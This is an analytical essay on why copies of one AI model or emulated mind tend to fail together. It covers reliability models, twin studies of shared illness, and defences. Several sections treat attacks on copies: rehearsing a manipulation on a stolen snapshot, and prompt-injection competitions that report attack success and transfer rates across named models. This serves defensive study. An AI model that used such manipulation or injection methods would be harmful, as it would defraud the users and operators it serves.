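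More capable models still seem to fail together. Beaumaster and Schrater looked at players who had received a hint, which was the only evidence about their convention. GPT-5.4-mini misread 32% of them and Opus 5.5 misread 11%. The chance that three copies all misread the same player fell only from 16% to 9%. If the copies' errors were independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. Beaumaster and Schrater define the effective number differently, as the number of independent observers who would all be wrong together as often as the copies are. By that measure, three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were equivalent to 1.64 observers and three copies of Opus 5.5 to only 1.11. Opus 5.5 made fewer errors, but most of those it still made affected every copy. Letting it reason at much greater length didn't change this.

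### The beta-factor model

Averages are the wrong thing to look at if the worry is that no copy will be left working. Reliability engineers have a simple model for that case. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) attributes it to Fleming and describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. The model splits each component's failures into independent ones and common-cause ones that disable the whole group. The beta factor, β, is the common-cause fraction. If each copy fails with probability *p*, all *n* copies fail with probability of roughly

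β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

Suppose each of three copies fails on 1% of trials, and a tenth of those failures come from a shared fault that makes all three fail together. The shared fault then occurs about once in 1,000 trials. The chance that all three fail independently on the same trial is 0.009³, or less than one in a million, so the total rate of triple failure is still about one in 1,000. Treating all failures as independent would give 0.01³, or one in a million, which is too low by a factor of 1,000.

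The first spare copy cuts the chance of total failure from 10 in 1,000 to about 1.08. A second spare cuts it to 1.0007, and a billion more would leave it at 1 in 1,000. This limit exists even though ρ is only about 0.1 in this example, low enough to make a large population worth as many as ten independent minds for averaging.

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* puts typical beta factors at 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher where components share their design, environment or maintenance. Copies of one template share their design completely, and often their environment and maintenance too, so the usual range is probably too low for them. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, bases its estimates for nuclear plants on real events that staff at Idaho National Laboratory find by searching failure reports, but nobody has a comparable record for copied minds.

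Without an estimate of how strongly copies fail together, an analyst can still try a range of values. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for three AI agents that decide by majority vote. If all of the strongest agent's failures are common-cause, the group can never be more reliable than that agent. Adding agents also doesn't reduce the chance that the program counting the votes fails.

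The beta-factor model assumes that every shared event disables every component. This suits a date bug better than a manipulation that works on a third of the copies. The alpha-factor model is more detailed and estimates what share of events disable one component, two components, and so on up to the whole group. For copies, the record from the fifth step of the procedure supplies the counts needed for these estimates.

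### Why the same correlation can hide different dangers

Suppose two populations face the same 400 tasks. In population A, every copy fails three of the tasks, and each copy has a one-in-five chance of failing each of another 25. In population B, each copy has a one-in-two chance of failing each of 16 tasks. No copy in either population fails any other task.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
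| Failure rate of one copy | 2% | 2% |
| Two given copies both fail | 1% | 1% |
| ρ | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Ten given copies all fail | 1 task in 133 | 1 task in 25,600 |
| A billion copies all fail | 1 task in 133 | Effectively never |

The average copy fails on eight tasks in both populations (3 + 25/5 in A, 16/2 in B), and two given copies fail together on four (3 + 25/25 in A, 16/4 in B). Individual failure rates and pairwise correlations therefore can't distinguish A from B, even though A can lose every copy in a day. An insurer that set aside capital based on ρ alone would treat them as equally risky.

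*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that for three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the models fail together. Chen compared predicted and actual joint failure on 330 mathematics problems attempted by 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation predicted 2.1%, and a version fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3%. The statistical model was accurate for pairs, but it underestimated joint failure more and more as the pool grew. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 8%. Even so, the predictions were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, and a population of billions is far larger than any pool Chen tested.

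The format of a test can also hide shared failures. Chen gave models 79 multiple-choice science questions, and for each question, at least one model chose the right answer. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed on the same ten questions. If enough models choose from a short list, one of them is likely to pick the right answer by luck. A defender should therefore prefer tasks that a copy cannot pass by guessing.

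Rare faults are harder to detect. If a fault disables every copy on one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss it about 90% of the time. Adding this fault to population B would raise ρ by less than 0.01, so measuring the correlation wouldn't reveal it either. In general, an operator who sees no total failure in *N* randomly chosen tasks can be 95% confident only that the rate of total failure is below about 3/*N*. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million tasks. Running more copies on the same tasks doesn't help, because it doesn't test any new situations.

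The fifth step therefore requires investigation as well as calculation. The operator should first check by hand every task on which all the copies failed, because a wrong answer key looks exactly like a universal fault. The operator should then vary those tasks to find out what triggers the failure, and afterwards search deliberately for unusual conditions that random sampling would seldom reach. An attacker will search in the same way, and the 3/*N* rule does not apply when an attacker chooses the task.

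### Predicting shared errors from ordinary text

Someone choosing between templates might want a warning before running thousands of tests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* tests whether ordinary writing can provide one. Its authors collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, about 190,000 in all, and measured how different the models' texts were with a file-compression program. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. With *C* for compressed length, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

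(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

Two texts can also compress well together simply because they use the same characters with similar frequency. The correction for this effect involved shuffling each text at random, measuring the distances again, and keeping only the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts could not explain. Models further apart on the uncorrected measure shared slightly more errors, while models further apart on the corrected measure shared fewer.

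The errors came from ten unrelated sets of test questions. Each of the 703 pairs of models received a score for how often both gave the same wrong answer, beyond what chance would produce. The score averaged 0.167 among the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086, or 48% lower, among the least alike. A more familiar measure, the difference in meaning between two models' responses, showed no such trend.

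Distance only weakly predicts how often a particular pair will share errors. After allowing for ability and differences in meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared errors averaged −0.216, which accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. The correlation was negative on all ten sets of questions, but clearly different from zero on only four. Nobody has yet shown that picking models this way makes a group of them more reliable, and because the method compares pairs, it cannot measure the risk of total failure, a limitation it shares with ρ. It could help an operator decide which combinations of templates to test first.

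### From language models to emulations

The formulas and the procedure apply to any minds, but the measured values of ρ do not carry over to emulations. Almost all of those values come from wrong answers to test questions, and there is no reason to expect psychological breakdown or susceptibility to a swindler to have the same correlation. Preference training, which raised ρ in Llama-based models, has no obvious counterpart in a brain scan.

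Emulated copies could be more or less correlated than AI instances. If the emulator is deterministic, two copies restarted from one snapshot and given the same input will do the same thing, and ρ will be 1. Any noise in the emulation, or any difference in the copies' input, will lower ρ by an unknown amount. Copies that have lived apart for years should differ more, whereas the AI instances in these studies began each test with almost no history of their own.

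Living people are the best available comparison for emulations of different people. Beaumaster and Schrater analysed 6,608 human forecasters and found that groups of three were all wrong about a question 2.7 times as often as three independent forecasters of the same accuracy would be. Replacing one clan with many would therefore reduce shared errors but not eliminate them.

An operator with working emulations could measure most of this directly. It could use snapshots to put the same person in the same situation hundreds of times, which no psychologist can do today. It could also test copies that left the template a day, a year and ten years earlier to find out how quickly experience lowers ρ. To measure breakdowns, however, the operator would have to cause them. If the copies can suffer, millions of trials would be very hard to justify, and without them the bound on the chance of total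 breakdown would remain loose.

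## Exploits that work on every copy of one template

Anyone who can restart a snapshot hundreds of times, including someone who stole it, can study the mind in it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that experiments on exact copies could reveal psychological weaknesses and let an attacker perfect a manipulation before using it on a whole clan of copies. If one approach fails, the attacker can reset the copy and try another. The reset erases the copy's memory of the attempt and the real targets never hear of it, so only the attacker learns from the failures.

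### What a rehearsal costs

In a hypothetical case, a billion copies of one woman work around the world, and a thief has a snapshot of her. A randomly chosen pitch, delivered in a half-hour conversation, has a one-in-a-million chance of persuading her to hand over her employer's money. The thief needs a million conversations on average, which is 500,000 hours, or about 57 years, as she experiences time. With 100 copies running in parallel at 1,000 times human speed, the search takes five hours on average, and 15 hours gives a 95% chance of success.

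The search averages 1.8 subjective seconds per target across a billion identical targets. If the targets were a billion different people, the thief would have to steal a snapshot of each one and run a new search each time, which would take about 570,000 years on the same hardware.

The thief's profit also depends on the size of the clan. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, so 500,000 subjective hours of rehearsal cost about the same whether they take five hours or fifty years. He also expects most wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware. If an hour's pay roughly equals the cost of running an em for an hour, a thief who takes one hour's pay from each of a billion copies collects about 2,000 times the cost of the rehearsal. With only one victim, the rehearsal would cost far more than the thief could take.

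These results depend heavily on the one-in-a-million figure. If the manipulation worked once in a trillion conversations, the search would take 570 years on the same hardware and use 500 subjective hours per target. A mind that resistant would be fairly safe from blind trial and error.

A thief with snapshots can build on partial success, however. *Secure homes for digital people*, an essay on protecting digital people from whoever holds their code, points out that an attacker only has to find one situation in which the person lets their guard down, and can escalate from there. Suppose the manipulation consists of three ten-minute steps, each of which succeeds once in 100 attempts. A thief who starts from the beginning every time still needs a million conversations, which take well over 100,000 subjective hours even if the thief abandons each one at the first failure. A thief who saves a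 snapshot after each successful step needs only about 300 attempts, or 50 subjective hours. But the thief has to recognise partial progress, which may be hard if the woman hides her doubts.

The thief also needs a manipulation that works repeatedly. On a deterministic emulator any success will repeat, but if random noise affects the outcome, one success may have been luck. Rerunning a successful pitch 100 times takes another 50 subjective hours, which adds little to a 500,000-hour search.

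### Biases and persuasion

The woman in the example has a working brain on a working computer, and the thief exploits only her judgement. Some attacks of this kind would be hard to recognise. For example, an employer with a stolen snapshot could rehearse a pay negotiation until it knew the lowest wage a clan would accept, then offer every copy slightly more. Each copy would think it had made a reasonable deal.

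Experiments on persuading living people mostly measure average effects across many different listeners, so we can learn little from them about what a manipulator could achieve with a million attempts on one person.

The targets might try to detect a rehearsal. Hanson expects ems to spend some time in simulations they cannot distinguish from reality. He thinks an em in an unusual situation will suspect a simulation and behave especially loyally. That could protect a clan against crude bribes, but the thief would rehearse on a copy with the same suspicions and discard any approach that aroused them.

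Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people might interact with extremely persuasive AI systems only through a guardian AI. Copied minds could use guardians too, but if they all used the same one, an attacker who obtained a copy of that guardian could rehearse attacks on it as well.

Persuasion can also lead to theft. *Secure homes for digital people* considers a case where a digital person is secure against every technical attack, but someone talks them into revealing their code. The attacker can then run the code and prepare better ways to manipulate the other copies.

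### Stolen snapshots

Hanson calls the unauthorised copying of a mind "mind theft". He expects most ems to fear it because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. But he also argues that slavery would bring little profit, because wages would barely exceed the cost of hardware. The chance to rehearse attacks on a stolen copy gives thieves a stronger motive, because knowledge of its weaknesses becomes more valuable as its clan grows.

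The copies may lose their livelihood to piracy even if nobody manipulates them. Bostrom and Shulman note that they might earn their living from the intellectual property they embody, such as expensive training. Much of a state's wealth could consist of such minds, and the state could lose it through a single act of piracy.

A large clan offers thieves many opportunities. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, or 144 in a 12-hour working day. A billion copies doing this would produce 144 billion archives a day, and a thief needs only one. Some ems may even let anyone copy and run them, which would let attackers rehearse on those copies before targeting the rest of the clan.

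An AI company's customers can also start a fresh instance for each attempt, without holding the model's weights. However, the company can look for their failed attempts because these happen on its computers, but it can't monitor an attacker who runs stolen or downloaded weights elsewhere.

*Secure homes for digital people* proposes two defences. The first, indistinguishability obfuscation, is a form of encryption that would scramble a person's program so that it still ran but nobody who held it could read or alter it. Current methods would make the program run roughly ten billion times slower. The author would not be surprised if better methods reduced this to a factor of two, but also finds 10 or 10,000 plausible. In an economy where wages barely cover hardware, even a factor of two could price a clan out of work. Obfuscation also doesn't prevent rehearsal, since a thief could keep restarting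 the scrambled program from the same saved state.

The second defence gives each person a single timeline. A tamper-resistant device counts the person's steps and signs each input together with the current step number. The person's program advances only with a signature for the right step. If a thief restores yesterday's snapshot, the device has already moved past yesterday's step numbers and can't sign different inputs for them, so the thief can't rehearse even one alternative conversation.

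The single timeline protects only snapshots that include it. A thief with an older snapshot can still rehearse, and in a clan, one unprotected snapshot of any member would be enough. The author also expects these protections to remain too expensive for most digital people. Keeping only a few snapshots, locked up and guarded, may therefore matter more than cryptography.

### Flaws in the software that runs the mind

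Searching for a flaw in the emulator can take much less computation than searching for a manipulation, because the attacker can often test the software without running a mind. *Secure homes for digital people* describes a hypothetical adversary who tries trillions of malicious inputs until one makes the software leak the person's code. The author thinks that today's software engineering couldn't prevent this unless the program was extremely simple, though writing a secure program may eventually be easier than making the cryptography fast enough.

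Bostrom and Shulman argue that such attacks would be tempting because an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can keep the hardware running and take over its economic production, whereas massacring a country's human population destroys that production. They add that shared vulnerabilities may favour attacks by one party on many, and that rare, very large events could account for much of the expected damage.

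*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) links the safety of emulation to property rights in computing time. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce those rights, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. This is because a thief could take control of a country's emulated workers and soldiers by seizing the computers that run them.

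Eckersley and Sandberg also think that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. In the invented case, the thief's 100 copies running at human speed would need about seven months to find the manipulation instead of five hours, giving the clan time to discover the theft. With less confidence, they suggest that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because it would increase the initial number of emulations. But this would make copies harder to protect, since an operator who does not understand a brain will struggle to repair it.

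The argument is convincing for software flaws and theft, but secure computers do little against persuasion, because a copy who believes a lie acts on it using computing time its owner has paid for.

### How far attacks carry over between AI models

Nobody can test emulated people yet, but AI models provide some evidence of how well an attack on one instance works on others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition in which 464 participants tried to make AI agents take harmful actions against their users' interests. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate is far higher than the rate for the woman in the invented case. Successes accumulated roughly in proportion to attempts, with no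 sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Many failed against the model they had originally beaten, even in the same scenario. At least half worked again against the Claude and GPT models. An attack that works half the time would leave about half of a population of instances able to raise the alarm after first encountering it.

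Attacks also carried over between models, much better in one direction than in the other:

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

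Attacks that beat a resistant model usually threatened weaker models too, while attacks on a weak model rarely worked on the most resistant ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to overcome strong safety training, an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. An attacker facing several clans might therefore do best to steal from the most resistant one. Changing the context does not always stop an attack either, since one group of almost identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

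These figures may overstate how easily attacks spread. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to use on another, and they knew more about their targets than most real attackers would. Only 44 of the attacks had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, so its row in the table is based on a small sample. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), adds that more capable models were not always more resistant, so a buyer cannot infer a model's security from its general ability.

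*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports more alarming results from an earlier competition, in which 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models produced more than 60,000 successes. The organisers used these data to build a test, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time across all the agents they tried. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, attacks that worked on one model usually worked on others. In the later competition, only 2.5% of the rerun attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. The competitions used different attacks and rules, so the contrast does not establish that models have become safer, but it does show that attacks do not inevitably succeed against every model.

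### Differences that spoil a rehearsal

A stolen snapshot goes out of date. While the thief rehearses, the real copies gather new memories, and a pitch that worked on the snapshot may fail on a copy who has since met a swindler. Suppose it now works on only one in 100 copies. The search then takes 180 subjective seconds per victim instead of 1.8, which would hardly deter a thief. But the attack succeeds on ten million copies instead of a billion, and most of the protection comes from the other 990 million, who can report it.

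A determined thief could steal snapshots of several copies with different careers, test manipulations on each, and keep only the ones that worked on all of them. Those manipulations would tend to exploit something that experience had not changed, such as temperament, so ordinary divergence between copies gives less protection against them.

A defender can also create differences on purpose and keep them secret. For instance, each copy could agree a private code with its bank, which would refuse any instruction without it. With a million possible codes, a thief who guessed once for each of a billion copies would succeed against about 1,000. The copies would have to draw their codes at random after separating. Otherwise they might all choose the same one, much as every copy of the first Code Red worm tried the same addresses. They would also have to change their codes often, because a code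 that a copy remembers will be in its next snapshot. Even then, the code would not help if the thief manipulated the copy into using it.

### One repair for every copy

Defenders can rehearse attacks too. They have the current template, while a thief may have an old one, and a single repair can protect a billion copies. But defenders have to find nearly every weakness, because a thief needs only one.

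Suppose the woman has 100 separate weaknesses, and a random conversation has a one-in-100-million chance of exploiting each one. The thief's chance per conversation is then still one in a million. To have a 95% chance of finding any particular weakness, the defender needs about 300 million conversations, or 150 million subjective hours. This is 300 times as long as the thief's average search, but only nine minutes for each copy protected. About five weaknesses would remain, and the thief would need 100 hours instead of five to find one. With 23 minutes per copy, the defender would have a 95% chance of finding all 100.

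A very thorough search is therefore worthwhile for a large population. The calculation assumes that the weaknesses are limited in number and equally easy to find, that the defender can repair each one, and that no repair creates another. Real weaknesses probably include some so rare that the defender will miss them. In an earlier post on testing AI agents, CAISI advises evaluators to keep adapting their tests, because new attacks can expose problems in a system that already resists known attacks.

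Newer models can still be much harder to attack. In the tests by Dziemian and colleagues, the rerun attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. It is unclear from these figures whether Google fixed specific flaws or made the model more resistant in general. Either way, everyone who switches to the new model gets the added resistance, and the old model remains vulnerable for those who keep using it.

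The repair depends on the weakness. An operator can correct a programming error in the emulator without changing anyone's character. A warning may be enough against a trick, though a warning sent to a billion copies will probably reach the attackers too. The operator can also change the job, such as by requiring a second person's approval for large payments, which leaves the copies just as easy to persuade but makes persuading them less useful. Editing the copied mind is the last resort, and Hanson assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood to allow more than a limited set of tweaks.

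### Whether the copy must consent

Correcting the emulator or changing a payment rule need not raise a question of consent, but editing a mind does. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should use an AI for work without its informed consent if it can give it. The case for asking before changing its values seems at least as strong. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that a morally acceptable course of AI development should avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten people and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. A forced repair may reduce the threat to people while adding to the mistreatment of AI systems.

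Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting snapshots, or earlier saved states of a mind, observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. In the invented case, the operator would save the woman's state, edit one copy and let her live with the change for a year. The operator would then restart the saved state, which would examine how the edited copy had fared and decide. The edited copy might defend her new motives simply because she now had them, but the earlier one would have no such reason. If an attacker has taught a copy to refuse repair, a snapshot from before the attack would be a better judge than that copy.

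One copy's approval would not obviously bind the others. After ten years apart, one might value her trusting nature while another might be glad to lose it. Bostrom and Shulman say that closely related instances may have some collective rights and responsibilities, but their examples, intellectual property and reputation, are far less personal than a change of character. An operator can respect a copy's refusal and still protect everyone else by withdrawing its access to money or isolating it from other copies.

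The operator could also abuse rehearsal to obtain consent. It could phrase the request a thousand ways, reset the copy after each refusal and publish only the conversation in which she agreed. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect even minds as capable as a human adult, especially when someone has engineered the consent. An independent reviewer would need the record of every attempt, including those the copy no longer remembers.

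## Simultaneous psychological breakdown across copies of one emulated mind

The members of a clan could also break down together without anyone attacking them. The snapshot may contain a latent disorder, such as a tendency to psychosis that the original person never showed. Every copy may have the same breaking point and meet the same stress. The copies may age together, since they started at the same age and run at the same speed. Or they may all learn something distressing, for instance that they are copies due for deletion.

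### Copies that age together

In a hypothetical example, a man has a disorder that will appear when he reaches a subjective age of 60, give or take a year. An operator takes a snapshot of his mind at 50 and runs a billion copies of it at 1,000 times human speed. Ten subjective years pass in about 3.7 days, and one year in just under nine hours. The copies work normally for three days, and then nearly all of them fall ill within about nine hours of the 3.7-day mark. At ordinary speed, the same outbreak would take two years, which might be long enough to train replacements.

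The first cases would give some warning. If the age of onset follows a bell curve, with 95% of copies within a year of 60, the earliest of the billion would fall ill about three subjective years, or 26 real hours, before the average copy. About 13 hours later a million would be ill, and 13 hours after that, half a billion. But the length of this warning depends on the extreme edge of the curve, which is the hardest part to estimate.

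The example is not extreme by the standards of Hanson's forecast. He expects the typical em to run at about 1,000 times human speed, and most ems to be near their most productive age, which he puts at 50 or more. In large labour markets, he expects teams that employers copy together to retire together. Copies restarted every morning from one stored snapshot would avoid breaking down with age, but they would not learn from their work.

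Hanson also expects every em to become fragile with age, whether or not it has a disorder. In *More than death, fear decay*, he argues that complex systems usually lose flexibility as they adapt to their surroundings. Software becomes harder to change, and a machine-learning system trained in one field is harder to retrain for a very different one. Because the parts of such a system have adapted to one another, nobody can simply replace the worn ones, as a mechanic can with a car. He guesses that after a few subjective centuries, employers would have to replace ems with copies made from new scans of young humans. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he put the limit at roughly one subjective century, which an em running at 1,000 times human speed would reach in about five weeks.

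Lemire (2015) states Hanson's idea as a law covering all software, including advanced intelligences, and notes that one could justify it by analogy with human ageing. The analogy supports the idea only weakly for emulations, because living people gain experience while their brain tissue deteriorates, and it is hard to tell which of the two makes them less flexible. An emulator might leave out the deterioration, and if that is the main cause, copies could stay flexible for much longer than Hanson expects. Hanson himself identifies one exception, generalist species, which have kept adapting over very long periods. He takes this as a sign that evolution has produced a way to prevent decay, but one that has serious drawbacks.

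Hanson describes a gradual loss of competitiveness, so an employer should have time to train successors. The risk is that a clan's most experienced members would all need replacing within the same few weeks.

### What identical twins show

Identical twins are the nearest thing to copies that psychiatrists can study. Denmark keeps national registers of twins and of psychiatric treatment, so researchers can count how often both twins become ill. *Heritability of Schizophrenia and Schizophrenia Spectrum* (2017) covers 31,524 pairs. When one identical twin had schizophrenia, the other had it too in 33% of cases, compared with 7% for fraternal twins. Ottesen, Meluken and colleagues used Danish registers to find identical pairs in which at least one twin had a mood disorder (*Clinical Characteristics, Life Adversities and Personality Traits in Monozygotic Twins*, 2018). Both twins were ill in 12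 of the 48 pairs with bipolar disorder and in 23 of the 259 pairs with depression.

Those counts amount to 25% and 9% of pairs, but they are not comparable with the 33% for schizophrenia, which is the chance that an ill person's twin is also ill. *Thinking positively*, a study of high intelligence in twins, shows how to calculate this chance from counts of pairs. If both twins are ill in *C* pairs and only one is ill in *D* pairs, it is 2*C*/(2*C* + *D*).

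| Disorder | Chance that an ill person's identical twin is also ill |
|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 33% |
| Bipolar disorder | 40% |
| Depression | 16% |

The bipolar figure comes from only 48 pairs. The registers also miss people who never attended a psychiatric department, which probably matters most for depression. Other research gives similar or higher concordance for psychosis. *Concordance of positive, negative and disorganised psychotic syndromes in five twin samples* reports 38% to 41% for a narrowly defined syndrome of hallucinations and delusions, and older studies summarised in *Detection of Morphological Abnormalities in Schizophrenia* report 41% to 65% for schizophrenia. For major depression, *Genetic Overlap Between DSM-IV Major Depressive Disorder and Suicidal Behaviors* reports a correlation of 0.43 between identical twins and 0.12 between fraternal twins.

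Nearly all of these figures are far below 100%, so chance and individual experience must matter a great deal. But copies should be more alike than twins. Twins' brains start to differ before birth, and twins then gather separate memories for decades, whereas copies are identical up to the moment of the snapshot. Copies' illnesses would also be closer together in time. A twin study counts both twins as ill even if one fell ill at 20 and the other at 40. For copies running at 1,000 times human speed, that 20-year gap would last about a week.

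### From pairs of twins to whole clans

Twin studies measure pairs, so they, like ρ, cannot show how often a whole clan would fail. The 33% figure for schizophrenia could mean that each copy of a vulnerable person has an independent one-in-three chance of falling ill, or that a third of cases come from a flaw that would disable every copy.

The Danish schizophrenia study uses a model that lies between these extremes. In a liability threshold model, many influences add up to a person's liability, which follows a bell curve across the population. Anyone whose liability exceeds a threshold becomes ill. The study estimated that genes account for 79% of the variation in liability, which implies a correlation of about 0.79 between identical twins. If 1% of people exceed the threshold, the model predicts that an ill person's identical twin has about a 36% chance of also being ill, close to the 33%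 observed. This figure is much lower than 0.79 because most ill people are only just over the threshold, so a small difference can keep their twin below it.

Nobody knows the correlation for copies. If it were 0.95, the same model would give these results:

| Correlation of liabilities | Chance that a second copy is ill if one is | Clans that lose over 90% of their copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | None |
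| 0.79 (identical twins) | 36% | About 1 in 1,900 |
| 0.95 (a guess for copies) | 67% | About 1 in 270 |

The average copy has a 1% risk in every row, but as the correlation rises, a larger share of the cases occurs in a few clans. At a correlation of 0.95, about four of Hanson's 1,000 clans would lose nearly all their members.

The model is only a rough guide. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* stresses that heritability describes variation across a particular population, not the risk to an individual. Estimates also depend on the method. *Genetic contributions to bipolar disorder* cites a heritability of 44% from a Swedish study of more than two million people, compared with 60% to 90% from twin studies.

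The risk also depends on who is scanned. Hanson expects competition to favour people who are not neurotic, which might reduce the risk. He also expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers and later ones to be of young people, who learn better. Ottesen and colleagues' patients first became ill at 23 on average, so someone scanned at 18 would have more of this risk ahead of them than someone scanned at 50.

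A template may be vulnerable to breakdown even if one of its copies stays well. *Detection of Morphological Abnormalities in Schizophrenia* reports a study by Kringlen and Cramer of pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had schizophrenia. The risk of schizophrenic disorders did not differ significantly between the healthy twins' children and the ill twins' children, which suggests that some healthy twins carried a vulnerability they never showed. *A Novel Model of Schizophrenia Age-of-Onset Data Challenges the Conventional Interpretations* offers one explanation, that chance decides when the illness begins. In this model, two susceptible twins have only about an 80% chance of both becoming ill by the age of 80. If that is right, an operator who runs copies for centuries will see some that had seemed unaffected fall ill.

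### Shared stress and bad news

Twin research also supports the idea that stress brings out a vulnerability. Ottesen and colleagues cite work by Kendler in which identical twins at risk of mood disorders were most likely to become ill if they had experienced a major stressful event in the previous year. A whole clan could experience such an event at once if wages collapsed or an employer lengthened every copy's shift on the same day. An attacker who had rehearsed on a stolen snapshot could also create the stress deliberately.

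Equal stress does not always have equal effects, though. Ottesen and colleagues studied 45 pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had a mood disorder, and found that the healthy twins had experienced as much adversity as the ill ones. The study compared total scores from questionnaires, so the twins may have suffered different things at different ages. Copies doing the same job in identical offices would be under much more similar stress, and might well respond more similarly.

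Replacing the copies each morning prevents strain from building up over months, but a task that can cause a breakdown within an hour can still affect every new set of copies.

Bad news could affect short-lived copies too, particularly news that they will be deleted at the end of the day. Hanson expects ems to see the end of such a copy as losing a part of themselves that they chose not to remember, rather than as death. Shulman points out that many people already hold views that might make deletion acceptable. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers believed or leaned towards believing that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built a functionally identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person would die. Shulman also imagines a soldier who would give her life for her country a hundred million times, provided other copies could carry on her projects.

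Competition would favour templates with such attitudes, but an attitude formed before copying may not last when a copy has only an hour left to live. Shulman acknowledges that the survey asked about a person's successor, not about other copies living at the same time. If one copy loses the template's calm, every copy could lose it.

In the short story "Lena", by the British writer qntm, most uploaded people wake up disoriented and soon panic. One man's snapshot becomes the standard template partly because he wakes up willing to work. Every copy of him starts in the state of mind he was in when he was scanned. An operator could exploit this by choosing the moment of the scan carefully, but every copy would also inherit any hidden anxiety he had at that moment.

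### Changes that raise output and the risk of insanity

Competition could also make clans less stable over time by pushing owners to adopt the alterations Shulman warns of, which raise both productivity and the risk of insanity. Owners might alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such experiments to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make them more productive.

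Suppose an alteration raises output by 10% but adds a 1% chance per subjective year that the whole clan will collapse. At 1,000 times human speed, the owner gets the extra output at once, while the collapse comes after about five weeks on average. The clan has a 90% chance of running for the first 3.7 days without collapsing, and by then more cautious competitors may have lost their contracts. A trial on one clan for a subjective year would end without a collapse caused by the alteration 99% of the time.

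Customers might resist this pressure if they valued reliability. Hanson expects employers to want workers whose productivity varies little, and a hospital might pay extra for an unaltered clan. But the hospital would pay extra only if it knew about the risk, and the owner of an altered clan would have a reason to hide it.

An alteration could also create a shared weakness in otherwise unrelated clans. Shulman notes that some methods would work only on the emulation they were developed on, while others could be applied more widely. Hanson's forecast assumes about 1,000 useful tweaks to emulated minds. If every clan adopted the same tweak, a delayed side effect could disable emulations of quite different people. Shulman suggests that emulations might want a single global authority to restrain competition through such alterations, but warns that it could have objectionable values.

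### Watching for the first cases

An operator can look for the same signs as a psychiatrist, such as more mistakes, lost sleep, withdrawal from colleagues and strange beliefs, but vulnerable copies may show none of them while they are still well. Ottesen and colleagues gave identical twins a test of everyday functioning, on which a score above 11 indicates impairment. Twins who had been ill averaged 13.4. The healthy twins of people with mood disorders averaged 3.3, and twins from unaffected families averaged 3.4, so the test did not distinguish the vulnerable twins from the rest.

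Neuroticism scores did not clearly separate the two healthy groups either. People who had been ill scored higher, but Ottesen and colleagues measured neuroticism after the illness, and the illness itself may have raised the scores. An operator who picked a template for its low neuroticism might therefore be selecting someone who had not yet been ill.

The breakdown of one copy may reveal more about the others than their own test results do. In the Danish data, learning that a person's identical twin has schizophrenia raises that person's estimated risk from around 1% to 33%. In a population of a billion, a few copies will probably be ill at any time for unrelated reasons, so the operator also needs to look at how new cases cluster:

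| Pattern of new cases | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One clan, but various ages and jobs | A latent disorder whose timing depends on chance |
| One workplace or type of job, soon after a change there | Shared stress |
| One subjective age, on different dates | Ageing, or a disorder with a fixed timetable |
| Only copies that have heard a particular piece of news | A shared discovery |

The operator cannot always distinguish these patterns. Copies that started from one snapshot on the same day and run at the same speed are always the same age, so an illness caused by age looks much like one caused by an event on the day it appears.

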